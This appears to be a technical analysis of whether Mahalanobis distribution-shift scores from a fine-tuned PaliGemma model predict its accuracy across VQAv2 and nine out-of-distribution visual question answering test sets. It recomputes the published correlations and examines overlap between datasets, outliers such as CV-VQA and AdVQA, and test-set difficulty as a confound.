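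Shi and Lee's main model, X-VLM, has separate modules for images and questions, and further layers that combine them, so the researchers could take features from each without masking. PaliGemma's language model has no question-only module. Masking the training and test inputs in the same way keeps the comparison fair, but the image and question scores still describe features that the model does not use to answer, since it always has both inputs in normal use.

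None of the three embeddings includes an answer. *Directional Gradient Projection* mentions a shift score for image, question and answer together, but reports results only for the three embeddings without the answer. Such a score would have to use the model's own answers for new data that comes without correct ones.

### Fitting the Gaussian and scoring a test set

With μ and Σ estimated from the training embeddings, the shift score of a test set *T* is

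$$S(T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

To score 3,000 pairs of photographs and questions from blind users, the owner from the opening example needs the fine-tuned model, μ and Σ. The owner runs each pair through the model once to get a joint embedding, then uses the formula to turn the embedding into a distance. The owner then compares the average of the 3,000 distances with the average for held-out VQAv2 questions.

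The final layer has 2,048 features, so the covariance matrix Σ has 2,098,176 separate entries. VQAv2 has about 217 training questions per feature. If the features are Gaussian, estimating Σ from that many questions inflates squared distances for new inputs by less than 0.5%. The effective sample for image embeddings is a fifth as large, because each photograph has about five questions, but the inflation would still be only about 2%.

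This score uses a single Gaussian, unlike the class-conditional method of Lee and colleagues, which *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (2025) treats as the standard form of Mahalanobis detection. Good results for the class-conditional method on image classifiers are therefore only indirect evidence about the PaliGemma score. The sign can also be confusing, because *Directional Gradient Projection* describes its measure as a negative distance, as Shi and Lee do, but its equation and table contain positive distances.

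A single Gaussian can be biased towards whatever is most common in training. Every example Shi and Lee displayed of the inputs their joint score rated most familiar was a yes/no question. Among the 500 most familiar VQA inputs, such questions appeared about twice as often as expected by chance. They suggest that yes/no questions are common enough in the training data to pull the mean and covariance towards them. If PaliGemma's features behave similarly, a test set with few yes/no questions, such as VizWiz, would get a somewhat higher score for that reason alone.

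### What a class-conditional version would need

Earlier VQA models chose from a fixed list of answers, so each answer could easily be treated as a class. *Supplementary for Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (2024) reports a list of 3,129 answers for all the VQA models in Shi and Lee's tests. VQAv2's training set would then have about 140 questions per class on average, but the classes for "yes" and "no" would be huge and many others would have only a handful of questions. A covariance matrix shared by all classes could still be estimated well, but the means of the small classes would be unreliable.

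PaliGemma can output any string, so someone would have to define the classes. "White" and "off-white" would be separate classes unless someone merged them. Very different inputs can also share an answer. For example, "2" may be the number of dogs on a sofa or the number on a player's shirt, and a class that contains both is unlikely to form one Gaussian cluster.

The argument that links Gaussian classes to a softmax doesn't apply to these embeddings either. PaliGemma ends in a softmax over 257,216 possible tokens, but it produces the first token of an answer from the vector at the last input position. Huang and colleagues score averaged vectors, which never enter the softmax. A closer analogue of the 2018 method would take the vector at that position and use the first token of the answer as the class.

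Question types, such as "what color" or "how many", are probably the more practical classes, because the owner can identify a new question's type without knowing the answer. The score would follow Lee and colleagues' procedure with these types as the classes, using each new input's distance to the nearest mean or to the mean of its own type. For question and joint embeddings, this could catch inputs that fall between clusters, which can score as familiar under a single Gaussian.

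For image embeddings, grouping examples into classes by question type would give nearly the same score as fitting a single Gaussian. The same photograph often comes with questions of several types, so its embedding would count towards several classes, and the class means would nearly coincide.

Class-wise distributions can work for vision-language models when the classes are given. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) stores a distribution of features for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method still beat its competitors when the test labels were broader than the stored categories, so the classes apparently don't have to match the task exactly. This is mildly encouraging for using question types as classes in VQAv2, although VQAv2 has no categories as clearly defined as ImageNet's objects.

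### The ten test sets

Huang and colleagues score VQAv2's validation questions and nine OOD sets. The sizes are numbers of questions.

| Test set | Group | What differs from VQAv2 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | ID | Nothing by design | 214,354 |
| IV-VQA | Near OOD | Image edited to remove an object that doesn't affect the answer | 119,907 |
| CV-VQA | Near OOD | Image edited to remove an object that does affect the answer | 4,141 |
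| VQA-Rephrasings | Near OOD | Wording of the question | 162,020 |
| VQA-CP | Near OOD | How often each answer goes with each type of question | 219,928 |
| VQA-CE | Near OOD | Only questions on which common shortcuts fail | 63,298 |
| AdVQA | Near OOD | Questions that people wrote to make a model fail | 10,000 |
| TextVQA | Far OOD | Questions about text in the image | 5,000 |
| VizWiz | Far OOD | Photographs and spoken questions from blind people | 3,173 |
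| OK-VQA | Far OOD | Questions that require outside knowledge | 5,046 |

The near sets overlap heavily with VQAv2. VQA-CE is a subset of the validation set, so about 30% of the validation questions appear in both rows. VQA-Rephrasings has three new wordings for each question, but its size is divisible by four and not by three. This suggests it also includes the original questions, which would make a quarter of it ordinary VQAv2 questions.

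VQA-CP only redistributes existing VQAv2 questions and is larger than the validation set, so at least 5,574 of its questions must come from the model's fine-tuning data. Shi and Lee left it out of their benchmark because only the proportions change, and no individual image-question pair is out of distribution. A distance computed separately for each image and question can therefore detect almost no shift, however the answers change.

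Even the small sets have enough questions for a stable average. If individual distances in VizWiz had a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.18. The number of sets is more limiting. Any correlation between shift and accuracy has only ten points, one per set, so VizWiz counts as much as VQA-CP, which has nearly 70 times as many questions. The points are also not independent, since seven of the sets are VQAv2 or variants of it.

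### Comparing scores from different models

*Directional Gradient Projection* takes its features only from PaliGemma after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues extend the comparison in *FRAMES-VQA* to these sources:

- ViT for images and BERT for questions, two pre-trained models that each handle one kind of input
- PaliGemma before fine-tuning
- PaliGemma after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA
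- PaliGemma after linear probing, which trains only the final layer, and after LP-FT, which follows linear probing with further fine-tuning
- PaliGemma after FTP and SPD, which limit how far the weights can move from their pre-trained values

ViT provides only an image embedding and BERT only a question embedding. Each version of PaliGemma provides all three.

Each of these embeddings has its own mean and covariance, and so its own unit of distance. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and a test input lies 2 units from the mean. If fine-tuning halves the standard deviation but leaves the test input 2 units from the mean, the Mahalanobis distance rises from 2 to 4. A higher score after fine-tuning can therefore mean either that the training data have become more tightly packed or that the test inputs have moved away from the mean.

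Other changes leave no trace. If fine-tuning doubles every feature for all inputs, the standard deviation and the displacement both double, and the distance stays the same. More generally, applying an invertible matrix *A* to all embeddings turns Σ into *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

$$\big(A(z-\mu)\big)^\top\big(A\Sigma A^\top\big)^{-1}A(z-\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The score's scale also depends on the number of features. Huang and colleagues don't name the versions of ViT and BERT they used, but common versions have 768 or 1,024 features. The root-mean-square distance of the training data would be 27.7 or 32 for those versions, against about 45 for PaliGemma's 2,048 features. So a lower score from BERT than from PaliGemma would not show that the questions are closer to the training data in BERT's features than in PaliGemma's.

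The same problem arises between embeddings of a single model. In *Directional Gradient Projection*, the average score of VQAv2's validation data is 27.84 for images and 38.70 for questions, so a score of 35 would be well above average for images but below average for questions.

A fairer comparison would express each score relative to held-out data from the training source in the same embedding, for example as the percentage of VQAv2 validation inputs with a smaller distance. If a new input's image were at the 99th percentile and its question at the 60th, the image would be more unusual than the question, whatever the raw distances. A researcher who correlates scores with accuracy within one embedding can skip this step, because the correlation doesn't depend on the unit of distance.

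Labels based on a fixed cut-off depend on how tightly packed the training data are in the embedding space. Huang and colleagues label individual inputs as OOD using thresholds of 45 for images, 50 for questions and 60 for joint embeddings, which at least allows for differences between embeddings. But when they compare how several fine-tuned models distribute their attention, they split the inputs at 60 for every model. The same input could score above 60 in one model and below it in another merely because the training data are more tightly packed in one of them.

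They describe 60 as roughly the median score, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. For the model with ordinary fine-tuning, their measure of question tokens' attention averages 1.90 for inputs below 60, 1.42 for inputs above it and 1.89 overall. If the overall figure is a plain average over inputs, at most about 4% of them lie above the threshold, so the "OOD" group in that comparison is a small tail of extreme scores.

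### Are the distances the right size?

According to Ji's list, the vectors entering PaliGemma's language-model head have 2,048 features. If the covariance matrix is full-rank and unregularised, the root-mean-square distance of the training examples should be the square root of 2,048, or about 45.3. VQAv2's validation questions come from the same source as its training questions, so their root-mean-square distance should be almost the same.

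The averages in *Directional Gradient Projection* are much lower. The last column of the table shows how much individual distances would have to vary for that variation alone to explain the gap.

| Embedding | Average validation distance | Square of that average | Share of 2,048 | Standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 27.84 | 775 | 38% | 35.7 |
| Question | 38.70 | 1,498 | 73% | 23.5 |
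| Joint | 34.81 | 1,212 | 59% | 28.9 |

Averaging unsquared distances accounts for some of the gap. The effect would be negligible for Gaussian features, because their distances in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, but it could be large for features with heavy tails. For example, if 99% of the images lay about 24 units from the mean and 1% about 383 units, the average distance would be 27.84, while the root mean square would still be 45.3.

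Heavy tails are plausible, because Müller and Hein found that feature vectors vary a lot in length in some image models. PaliGemma's last step before the head guards against this by rescaling every token's vector to a standard length. It then applies a learned weight to each feature. Neither paper specifies whether the researchers took the features before or after that step.

How they inverted the covariance matrix could also explain the gap. With regularisation, directions whose variance is far below the added constant ε contribute almost nothing to the squared distance. If 775 directions had variances well above ε and the other 1,273 well below it, the average squared distance would be close to 775, which would match the image scores.

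Such additions are common. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance*, from LM-Polygraph, a software library for estimating language models' uncertainty, lists 15 constants for this purpose, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1. The effect of a constant depends on the variance of the features, since adding 0.1 barely changes a variance of 100 but makes a variance of 0.001 about 100 times larger. A pseudo-inverse that discards low-variance directions would have a similar effect to adding a constant.

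The order of the three figures fits this explanation. Image tokens leave the encoder with 1,152 features, and a linear layer expands them to 2,048, so they occupy at most 1,152 dimensions when they enter the language model. The later layers are nonlinear and can spread them into the remaining directions, but perhaps only slightly. Regularisation would then suppress more directions for images than for questions. This is a guess, and heavier tails for images would produce the same order.

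Fitting the Gaussian to a subsample is a less likely cause. When there are more training inputs than features, using a smaller sample makes new data look further away, which would raise the validation scores. A subsample could easily lower them only if it had fewer than about 2,048 inputs and the fit used a pseudo-inverse or regularisation.

Neither paper describes its method for inverting the matrix, and the published averages are compatible with heavy tails, regularisation, a pseudo-inverse or some combination. The average squared distance of the training embeddings used in the fit would help to distinguish these explanations. If it is 2,048, the low averages come from heavy tails, and a few extreme inputs account for much of the squared distance. If it is well below 2,048, the inversion has down-weighted or dropped some directions, possibly including low-variance ones of the kind that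 separated photographs from house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. In either case, 27.84 is a usable baseline for other image scores from the same model and fit, but it is not evidence that the validation images lie unusually close to the training data.

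## Do test sets with higher scores have lower accuracy?

Across the ten test sets in the PaliGemma experiments, accuracy tends to be lower where the average shift score is higher. For the model with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues report correlations between score and accuracy of −0.74 for image embeddings, −0.63 for question embeddings and −0.78 for joint embeddings. They say this supports the intuition that larger shifts degrade performance. The published figures reproduce these correlations, but most of the joint correlation comes from the gap between the three far sets and the other seven. The far sets also had the lowest accuracy before fine-tuning on VQAv2.

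### The published correlations

The supplement by Huang and colleagues gives correlations for six versions of PaliGemma, each with its own embeddings.

| Version of PaliGemma | Image | Question | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.80 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.74 | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Linear probing | −0.82 | −0.55 | −0.81 |
| LP-FT | −0.75 | −0.58 | −0.80 |
| FTP | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
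| SPD | −0.52 | −0.61 | −0.79 |

The joint correlation varies the least, from −0.75 to −0.81. The image correlation ranges from −0.52 to −0.86, and with SPD it is weaker than the question correlation.

The six rows all use the same ten test sets, and the versions do well and badly on the same ones, so the rows are not independent confirmations. All five fine-tuned versions have their highest accuracy on IV-VQA and lowest on VizWiz.

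*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* gives different figures for the same experiment, 0.83 for images and 0.80 for joint embeddings. The positive sign is only a convention, but the sizes don't match the paper's own table. The accuracies and scores there yield 0.74 and 0.78 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.75 and 0.77 for the paper's new method. The later figures from Huang and colleagues are therefore better to use.

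### Recomputing the correlation from ten points

These are the values for ordinary fine-tuning from *Directional Gradient Projection*, with PaliGemma's accuracy before fine-tuning alongside.

| Test set | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Image score | Question score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | 54.42 | 86.29 | 27.84 | 38.70 | 34.81 |
| IV-VQA | 63.95 | 94.43 | 27.17 | 37.08 | 32.91 |
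| CV-VQA | 44.72 | 69.36 | 28.67 | 28.70 | 29.55 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 50.10 | 78.90 | 27.94 | 40.84 | 35.26 |
| VQA-CP | 54.29 | 86.21 | 27.92 | 38.84 | 34.81 |
| VQA-CE | 30.68 | 71.73 | 27.91 | 40.19 | 37.10 |
| AdVQA | 30.46 | 49.82 | 27.66 | 40.68 | 34.97 |
| TextVQA | 14.86 | 42.08 | 28.93 | 47.10 | 45.72 |
| VizWiz | 16.84 | 22.92 | 32.92 | 46.25 | 45.69 |
| OK-VQA | 28.60 | 48.30 | 27.98 | 48.20 | 40.91 |

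Neither paper contains the calculations that follow, which use the rounded values in this table. They reproduce all three published correlations for ordinary fine-tuning.

A correlation of −0.78 means that a straight line fitted to the joint scores accounts for about 61% of the variance in accuracy. Along that line, accuracy falls by 3.4 points for each extra unit of distance. A test set's actual accuracy typically differs from the line by about 15 points, so an owner who used the line to estimate accuracy could easily mistake a model that gets 70% right for one that gets 55% right.

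The ten test sets form 45 pairs. In 36 of them, the set with the higher joint score has the lower accuracy. In eight, it has the higher accuracy, and in one, the scores are tied.

With ten points, the correlation itself is uncertain. The usual approximation transforms *r* into a quantity that is roughly normal, with a standard error that depends only on the number of points *n*:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

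Here *z* is −1.05 and the standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.30.

That interval assumes the test sets are independent, but these are not. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) made IV-VQA and CV-VQA by erasing objects from VQAv2's photographs. Editing VQAv2's validation data gave them 119,907 examples for IV-VQA and 4,141 for CV-VQA, the same sizes that Huang and colleagues list, so both sets consist entirely of VQAv2 validation questions with altered images.

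VQA-CP is nearly a second copy of VQAv2. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, merged VQAv2's training and validation questions and grouped them by question type and answer. They then assigned whole groups to a new training or test split, stopping when the test split had about a third of the data. If the test split drew on VQAv2's training and validation questions in proportion to their size, PaliGemma would have seen about two thirds of the test questions, or about 148,000, during fine-tuning.

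The overlap doesn't seem to have raised the accuracy, which is 86.21% on VQA-CP and 86.29% on VQAv2's validation questions. But it does make the two sets nearly the same data point, with identical joint scores of 34.81. VQA-CP is meant for models trained on its own training split, where the common answers to each type of question differ from those in the test split. A model trained on VQAv2 has already seen much of what VQA-CP reserves for testing. When SAN, an older model, was trained and tested on VQA-CP's own splits, its accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 52.0% on the ordinary VQAv2 split.

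There is no exact way to correct the interval for this overlap. If the ten sets were only as informative as five independent ones, for example, the interval would run from −0.98 to 0.32, which includes zero.

### Most of the correlation comes from the far sets

Leaving out some of the sets shows which ones the result depends on.

| Sets included | Image | Question | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.74 | −0.63 | −0.78 |
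| All but VizWiz | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.67 |
| All but CV-VQA | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| VQAv2 and the six near sets | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| VQAv2 and the near sets without CV-VQA | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.47 |

Across VQAv2 and the six near sets, the joint score has almost no linear relationship with accuracy, although accuracy ranges from 50% to 94%. Across all ten sets, a label of 0 for these seven and 1 for the three far sets correlates with accuracy at −0.81, slightly more strongly than the joint score does. Anyone who knows where the datasets came from can assign that label without running a model.

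Comparing the test sets in pairs shows the same pattern. In all 21 pairs of a far set and one of the other seven sets, the set with the higher joint score has lower accuracy. Among the 21 pairs within those seven sets, this holds for 13 and fails for seven, with one tie. All seven failures involve CV-VQA or AdVQA.

The joint score is also nearly the same for two of the far sets, TextVQA (45.72) and VizWiz (45.69), but the model answers 42% of TextVQA questions correctly and only 23% of VizWiz questions.

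The image correlation depends heavily on VizWiz, which has an image score of 32.92, while the other nine sets score between 27.17 and 28.93. Huang and colleagues also observe in their histograms that image shifts are minimal for most of the datasets except VizWiz. A single distant point with very low accuracy can produce a strong correlation even if the other points are only weakly correlated.

With CV-VQA excluded, the question score tracks accuracy across the near sets better than the joint score does, with a correlation of −0.77. This is some evidence that the question score reflects more than whether a test set is near or far. But the correlation uses only six overlapping datasets, whose scores span less than four units, and it leaves out the set that fits worst. Whether excluding CV-VQA is fair depends on why its score is so low.

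### CV-VQA: the lowest score and middling accuracy

CV-VQA has the lowest joint score of the ten test sets, 29.55, but the model's accuracy on it is 17 points lower than on VQAv2. Huang and colleagues call CV-VQA an outlier and suggest that the cause is its small sample or some problem with the dataset.

Sample size is an unlikely explanation, because CV-VQA has more questions than VizWiz and its joint score is more than five units below VQAv2's.

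The way the set was built offers a better explanation. Agarwal and colleagues picked only counting questions, such as how many dogs there are, and kept those where the agreed answer matched the number of labelled objects in the photograph. They then erased one object and lowered the correct answer by one. All the questions are therefore of one common kind, and a set that narrow can get a low score. The three scores fit this explanation. CV-VQA's question score is 28.70, ten units below VQAv2's, while its image score is the third highest of the ten sets.

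Counting questions are also hard when the photographs are unedited. Agarwal and colleagues tested three older models on these questions with the original photographs, and the models' accuracy was 10 to 14 points lower than on VQAv2 as a whole. The best of the three scored 49.9% on the counting questions and 61.1% overall. Most of PaliGemma's 17-point deficit could therefore come from the difficulty of counting, and a little from the erased objects.

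If this is right, CV-VQA can't be discarded as a faulty measurement, because it contains familiar questions that the model answers badly. An owner whose users mostly asked the model to count things would have the same problem. In that case, the correlation of −0.87 without CV-VQA overstates how well the score tracks lost accuracy.

### AdVQA: ordinary distance and half the answers wrong

AdVQA is the clearer counterexample. Its joint score is 34.97, compared with 34.81 for VQAv2's validation questions, but the model's accuracy is 49.8% on AdVQA and 86.3% on the VQAv2 questions. The line fitted to all ten sets predicts an accuracy of about 72% at AdVQA's score.

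Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) created the dataset in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* by showing people a photograph and asking them to find a question that a leading VQA model would get wrong. The photographs came from COCO, which VQAv2 also uses. Other people then checked that each question was valid and that the model's answer was wrong. Of the 75,669 questions people tried, 28,522 passed.

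The resulting questions look ordinary. For one photograph, the VQAv2 question is how many cats there are, and three models all answer it correctly. The AdVQA question is what brand the television is, and all three get it wrong. Both questions are short, plainly worded and about the same picture, so their embeddings probably lie at similar distances from the training mean.

Human agreement on the validation questions was 87.5% for AdVQA and 84.7% for VQAv2, so people do not find the AdVQA questions confusing. Yet the vision-language models that Sheng and colleagues tested scored only about 25% to 34% on the AdVQA test set, excluding the model used to collect the questions.

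Extra training on similar questions helped only slightly. VisualBERT, one of the models from that period, scored 70.4% on VQAv2 and 28.7% on AdVQA. After further fine-tuning on AdVQA's validation questions it reached 33.1%. That recovers about four of the 42 points, which suggests that most of the gap comes from hard questions and only a little from unfamiliar ones. (The extra training data were limited, so a larger set might have helped more.)

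The low distance therefore correctly reflects how close AdVQA's questions are to the training data, but people selected those questions because a model failed on them. Part of the accuracy loss may also come from a change in the answers, which a distance between inputs doesn't measure. AdVQA's annotators could choose "unanswerable", and it was the most common answer to questions that called for neither a number nor a yes or no.

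The question score doesn't track lost accuracy here either. It is two units higher for AdVQA than for VQAv2, and 0.16 higher still for VQA-Rephrasings. Yet the model gets 78.9% right on VQA-Rephrasings, 29 points more than on AdVQA.

People chose AdVQA's questions to make models fail, so a model's owner is unlikely to encounter a whole batch like it by accident. But ordinary users do ask about brands, small print and fine detail, and if they ask many such questions, accuracy could fall a lot without the score changing much.

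### Are the distant sets simply harder?

A correlation between distance and accuracy doesn't show that distance lowers accuracy, because the distant sets might have been hard for any model. PaliGemma's accuracy on the test sets before it was fine-tuned on VQAv2 is a rough way to check.

Accuracy before fine-tuning has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy afterwards and −0.81 with the fine-tuned model's joint score. The joint score's correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning is about as strong. Distance from VQAv2 therefore tracks the model's accuracy before fine-tuning on VQAv2 about as well as it tracks accuracy afterwards.

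A partial correlation measures how two quantities vary together once one has removed what a third quantity predicts about each of them. With *A* for accuracy after fine-tuning, *S* for the joint score and *B* for accuracy before fine-tuning,

$$r_{AS\cdot B}=\frac{r_{AS}-r_{AB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}=\frac{-0.782+0.936\times0.812}{\sqrt{(1-0.936^2)(1-0.812^2)}}\approx-0.11$$

So among test sets with the same accuracy before fine-tuning, accuracy afterwards was barely lower on those with a higher joint score. The partial correlation is −0.06 for the question score and −0.63 for the image score, but the image score's correlation is about zero without VizWiz.

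If distance from VQAv2 limits how well the model can apply what it learns there, fine-tuning on VQAv2 should improve accuracy least on the most distant sets. The gain in accuracy has a correlation of −0.46 with the joint score, but most of this again comes from VizWiz, which gained six points, by far the least of any set. Among the other nine sets, the correlation is −0.09. TextVQA has the highest joint score, yet it gained 27 points, nearly as much as VQAv2's 32.

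IV-VQA fits the expected pattern well, with the second-lowest joint score and the highest accuracy, 94.4%. But Agarwal and colleagues included only questions that all ten annotators answered identically. The three older models they tested scored 7 to 9 points higher on the unedited versions of such questions than on VQAv2 as a whole, so this selection alone could explain PaliGemma's eight-point advantage on IV-VQA. Such questions are probably also simpler and more typical, which would lower their distance too.

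Test sets with higher PaliGemma scores also tend to have lower accuracy for LLaVA-7B, another vision-language model. *Directional Gradient Projection* lists LLaVA's accuracies after fine-tuning on a tenth of VQAv2. Their correlation with PaliGemma's joint score is −0.78, the same as for PaliGemma's own accuracies. The score evidently reflects something about the datasets and not a weakness specific to PaliGemma. Distance from VQAv2 could have hurt both models, since LLaVA had also learned from it, but this comparison doesn't establish that as the explanation.

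Huang and colleagues come closer to separating the two explanations with a version of PaliGemma fine-tuned on GQA, another dataset of questions about images.

| Fine-tuning data | VQAv2 | Near sets, average | Far sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.42 | 45.70 | 20.10 |
| VQAv2 | 86.29 | 75.08 | 37.77 |
| GQA | 64.97 | 57.08 | 23.42 |

The far sets have the lowest accuracy in every row, so their low accuracy does not depend on fine-tuning with VQAv2. The comparison would be stronger evidence if GQA were very unlike VQAv2. If the two are similar, the far sets are probably distant from both.

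These results don't show that difficulty explains everything, because ten test sets are too few to separate its effect from that of distance when the two are so closely correlated. If the sets are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the partial correlation of −0.11 runs from about −0.72 to 0.60, so distance could still have a substantial effect.

Accuracy before fine-tuning may also partly measure distance from the pre-training data. *Directional Gradient Projection* notes that PaliGemma's pre-training included VQA tasks. If those tasks resembled VQAv2, the test sets furthest from VQAv2 would also be unfamiliar to the pre-trained model, which would lower its accuracy on them. Controlling for accuracy before fine-tuning would then remove part of the effect being measured.

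Early accuracy is also an imperfect measure of difficulty because it can depend on answer format. LLaVA scored 3.27% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning and 72.49% afterwards. VQAv2 can't have been that hard for it, and most likely its answers were not in the short form that exact matching requires. PaliGemma's early accuracies may have the same problem to a lesser degree, and the effect could vary between test sets.

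A better control would be the accuracy that PaliGemma reaches after fine-tuning on each set's own data, but comparable figures exist only for the three far sets. VizWiz and TextVQA have nearly the same joint score, but accuracy falls short of that level by about 51 points on VizWiz and 13 on TextVQA. VizWiz, which has by far the largest shortfall, also has a much higher image score than the other two sets, but three sets are too few to establish a correlation.

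### Other models and tasks

No published study appears to have repeated the PaliGemma analysis with Mahalanobis scores from another fine-tuned vision-language model. Huang and colleagues give accuracies for LLaVA, for PaliGemma with all its weights trained, and for the GQA version, but they don't report correlations between shift and accuracy for any of them.

They repeat the shift measurement with maximum mean discrepancy, another way to compare two samples, and find similar trends. This check covers VQAv2 and five of the other sets, but not CV-VQA or AdVQA. The original joint score already has a correlation of −0.97 with accuracy on those six sets, so the check was unlikely to reveal a problem.

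The most similar test on another vision-language model gave a less favourable result. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) used PathGen-CLIP, which matches microscope images of tissue with text, to detect tumours. They compared reference images from three hospitals that share a type of scanner with images from two hospitals that use other scanners. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals, with tumours in half the images.

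| Hospital | Mahalanobis shift, relative to reference batches | Change in AUROC for detecting tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Site 4 | about 130 times | about −0.25 |
| Site 5 | about 270 times | +0.03 to +0.05 |

Accuracy did not fall at the site with twice the shift, but it fell a great deal at the other. Guan and Zhou conclude that a shift in the inputs is a sign of change but does not reliably show whether the change is harmful. The three other shift measures they tried also flagged both sites.

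Unlike the PaliGemma work, this study used a model that had not been fine-tuned and reference images that were not its training data. Its 40 batches amount to only two independent cases, because each came from one of two hospitals. Its shift score is probably also different, measuring the distance between the mean of each batch and the mean of the reference images, since an average of individual distances in 512 dimensions would hardly grow 130-fold. Still, the two hospitals share the same task and the same balance of answers, which the VQA sets do not, and the hospital with the larger distance did not have the larger loss of accuracy.

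Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, found a trend closer to that of Huang and colleagues. They tested four LLaVA models on 27 natural variants of a set of questions about COCO images, made by changing the images, translating the questions, or both. They ordered the variants by severity, grouping the images by average embedding distance from the original data. Performance fell as severity rose, and it fell furthest when images and questions changed together. However, the distance was not a Mahalanobis distance, and GPT-4 rather than an exact-match rule judged the answers. Part of the trend also comes from languages such as Hindi and Greek, where one would expect a drop without measuring anything.

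Work on text-only models has dealt with test-set difficulty more directly. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three language models on real users' requests and tested them on requests from later months, other groups of users or other places. For each test, they also trained an "oracle" model on data from the same source as the test requests, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers. Because both models answered the same requests, a hard test set does not by itself make the model trained on different data look worse.

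The main measure of shift was MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and is close to 1 when they are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. Randomly drawn collections scored 0.96.

| What changed | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the oracle | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Shift scores and accuracy losses both grew as the time between training and test data lengthened, which supports using the scores as a warning. This relationship did not hold across different kinds of change. New groups of users had the lowest shift scores but about as many accuracy losses as new places, which had far higher scores.

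The low loss rate for time is partly due to the design. The oracle there trained on every month up to the test month, including the months the other model had trained on, so the two models shared much of their training data. The comparison between user groups and places doesn't have that problem, but both had loss rates near 90%, which left little room for the larger shift to produce a higher rate.

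## Which inputs drive the score, and does fine-tuning change it?

In the PaliGemma experiments, the questions influenced the joint score more than the photographs did. Across the ten test sets, the averages in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* give a correlation of 0.90 between the question score and the joint score. The correlation between the image score and the joint score is 0.63, or 0.40 if VizWiz is excluded.

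Within each test set, Huang and colleagues correlated the joint scores of individual inputs with their image scores and with their question scores, then averaged each correlation over the ten sets. The table shows these averages beside each model's accuracy.

| Version of PaliGemma | Image–joint correlation | Question–joint correlation | VQAv2 accuracy | Near sets | Far sets | All nine OOD sets |
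|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.34 | 54.42 | 45.70 | 20.10 | 37.17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.29 | 0.48 | 86.29 | 75.08 | 37.77 | 62.64 |
| Linear probing | 0.26 | 0.61 | 78.24 | 67.39 | 30.23 | 55.00 |
| LP-FT | 0.34 | 0.63 | 85.97 | 73.38 | 31.23 | 59.33 |
| FTP | 0.34 | 0.58 | 81.77 | 72.29 | 41.95 | 62.18 |
| SPD | 0.17 | 0.51 | 87.39 | 75.88 | 38.91 | 63.55 |

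Linear probing trains only the final layer (the head), and LP-FT follows it with further fine-tuning. FTP and SPD both limit how far the weights move from their pre-trained values. FTP keeps each layer within a distance of those values that it learns during training. SPD pulls a layer back towards them only when the next training step would reverse the layer's movement so far.

Before fine-tuning, the image and question scores correlate about equally with the joint score. After ordinary fine-tuning, the question score correlates more strongly with the joint score (0.48) than the image score does (0.29). Within a typical test set, the question score then accounts for only about 23% of the variance in joint scores, and the image score for about 8%.

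The question's influence may come from how the joint score combines its two parts. The formula averages the image and question features, then rescales the result by its variation in the training data, so the part that varies more in training has more influence. If, along one direction, the image and question parts are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, their sum has a standard deviation of 3.16. An image three standard deviations from its mean then moves the sum by 3 units, or 0.95 standard deviations of the sum. An equally unusual question moves it by 9 units, or 2.85 standard deviations. Fine-tuning would increase the question's influence if it made the question part vary more relative to the image part.

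Under linear probing, the question correlation rises from 0.34 to 0.61, which is hard to explain. Linear probing trains only the head, and the embeddings come from the layer before it, so neither the embeddings nor the correlations should change. Training the head may also have changed the question's input vectors, because Gemma, the language model inside PaliGemma, uses the same matrix to represent words at the input and to score them at the output. Another possibility is that the researchers processed the pre-trained model's features differently from those of the other models, in which case part of the rise under ordinary fine-tuning could be an artefact.

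Fine-tuning also appears to change the balance under another measure, maximum mean discrepancy. Huang and colleagues computed it between VQAv2's training data and several test sets, using 1,000 inputs from each. The table shows how much the values for two far sets exceed the value for VQAv2's validation data, in units of 0.0001.

| Test set and embedding | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning |
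|---|---|---|
| VizWiz, image | 3.60 | 2.90 |
| VizWiz, question | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| TextVQA, image | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| TextVQA, question | 1.82 | 1.90 |

The image gaps shrank by about a fifth, while the question gaps hardly changed. This is consistent with fine-tuning making the question relatively more important, but the measure also depends on the overall scale of the features, which fine-tuning can change.

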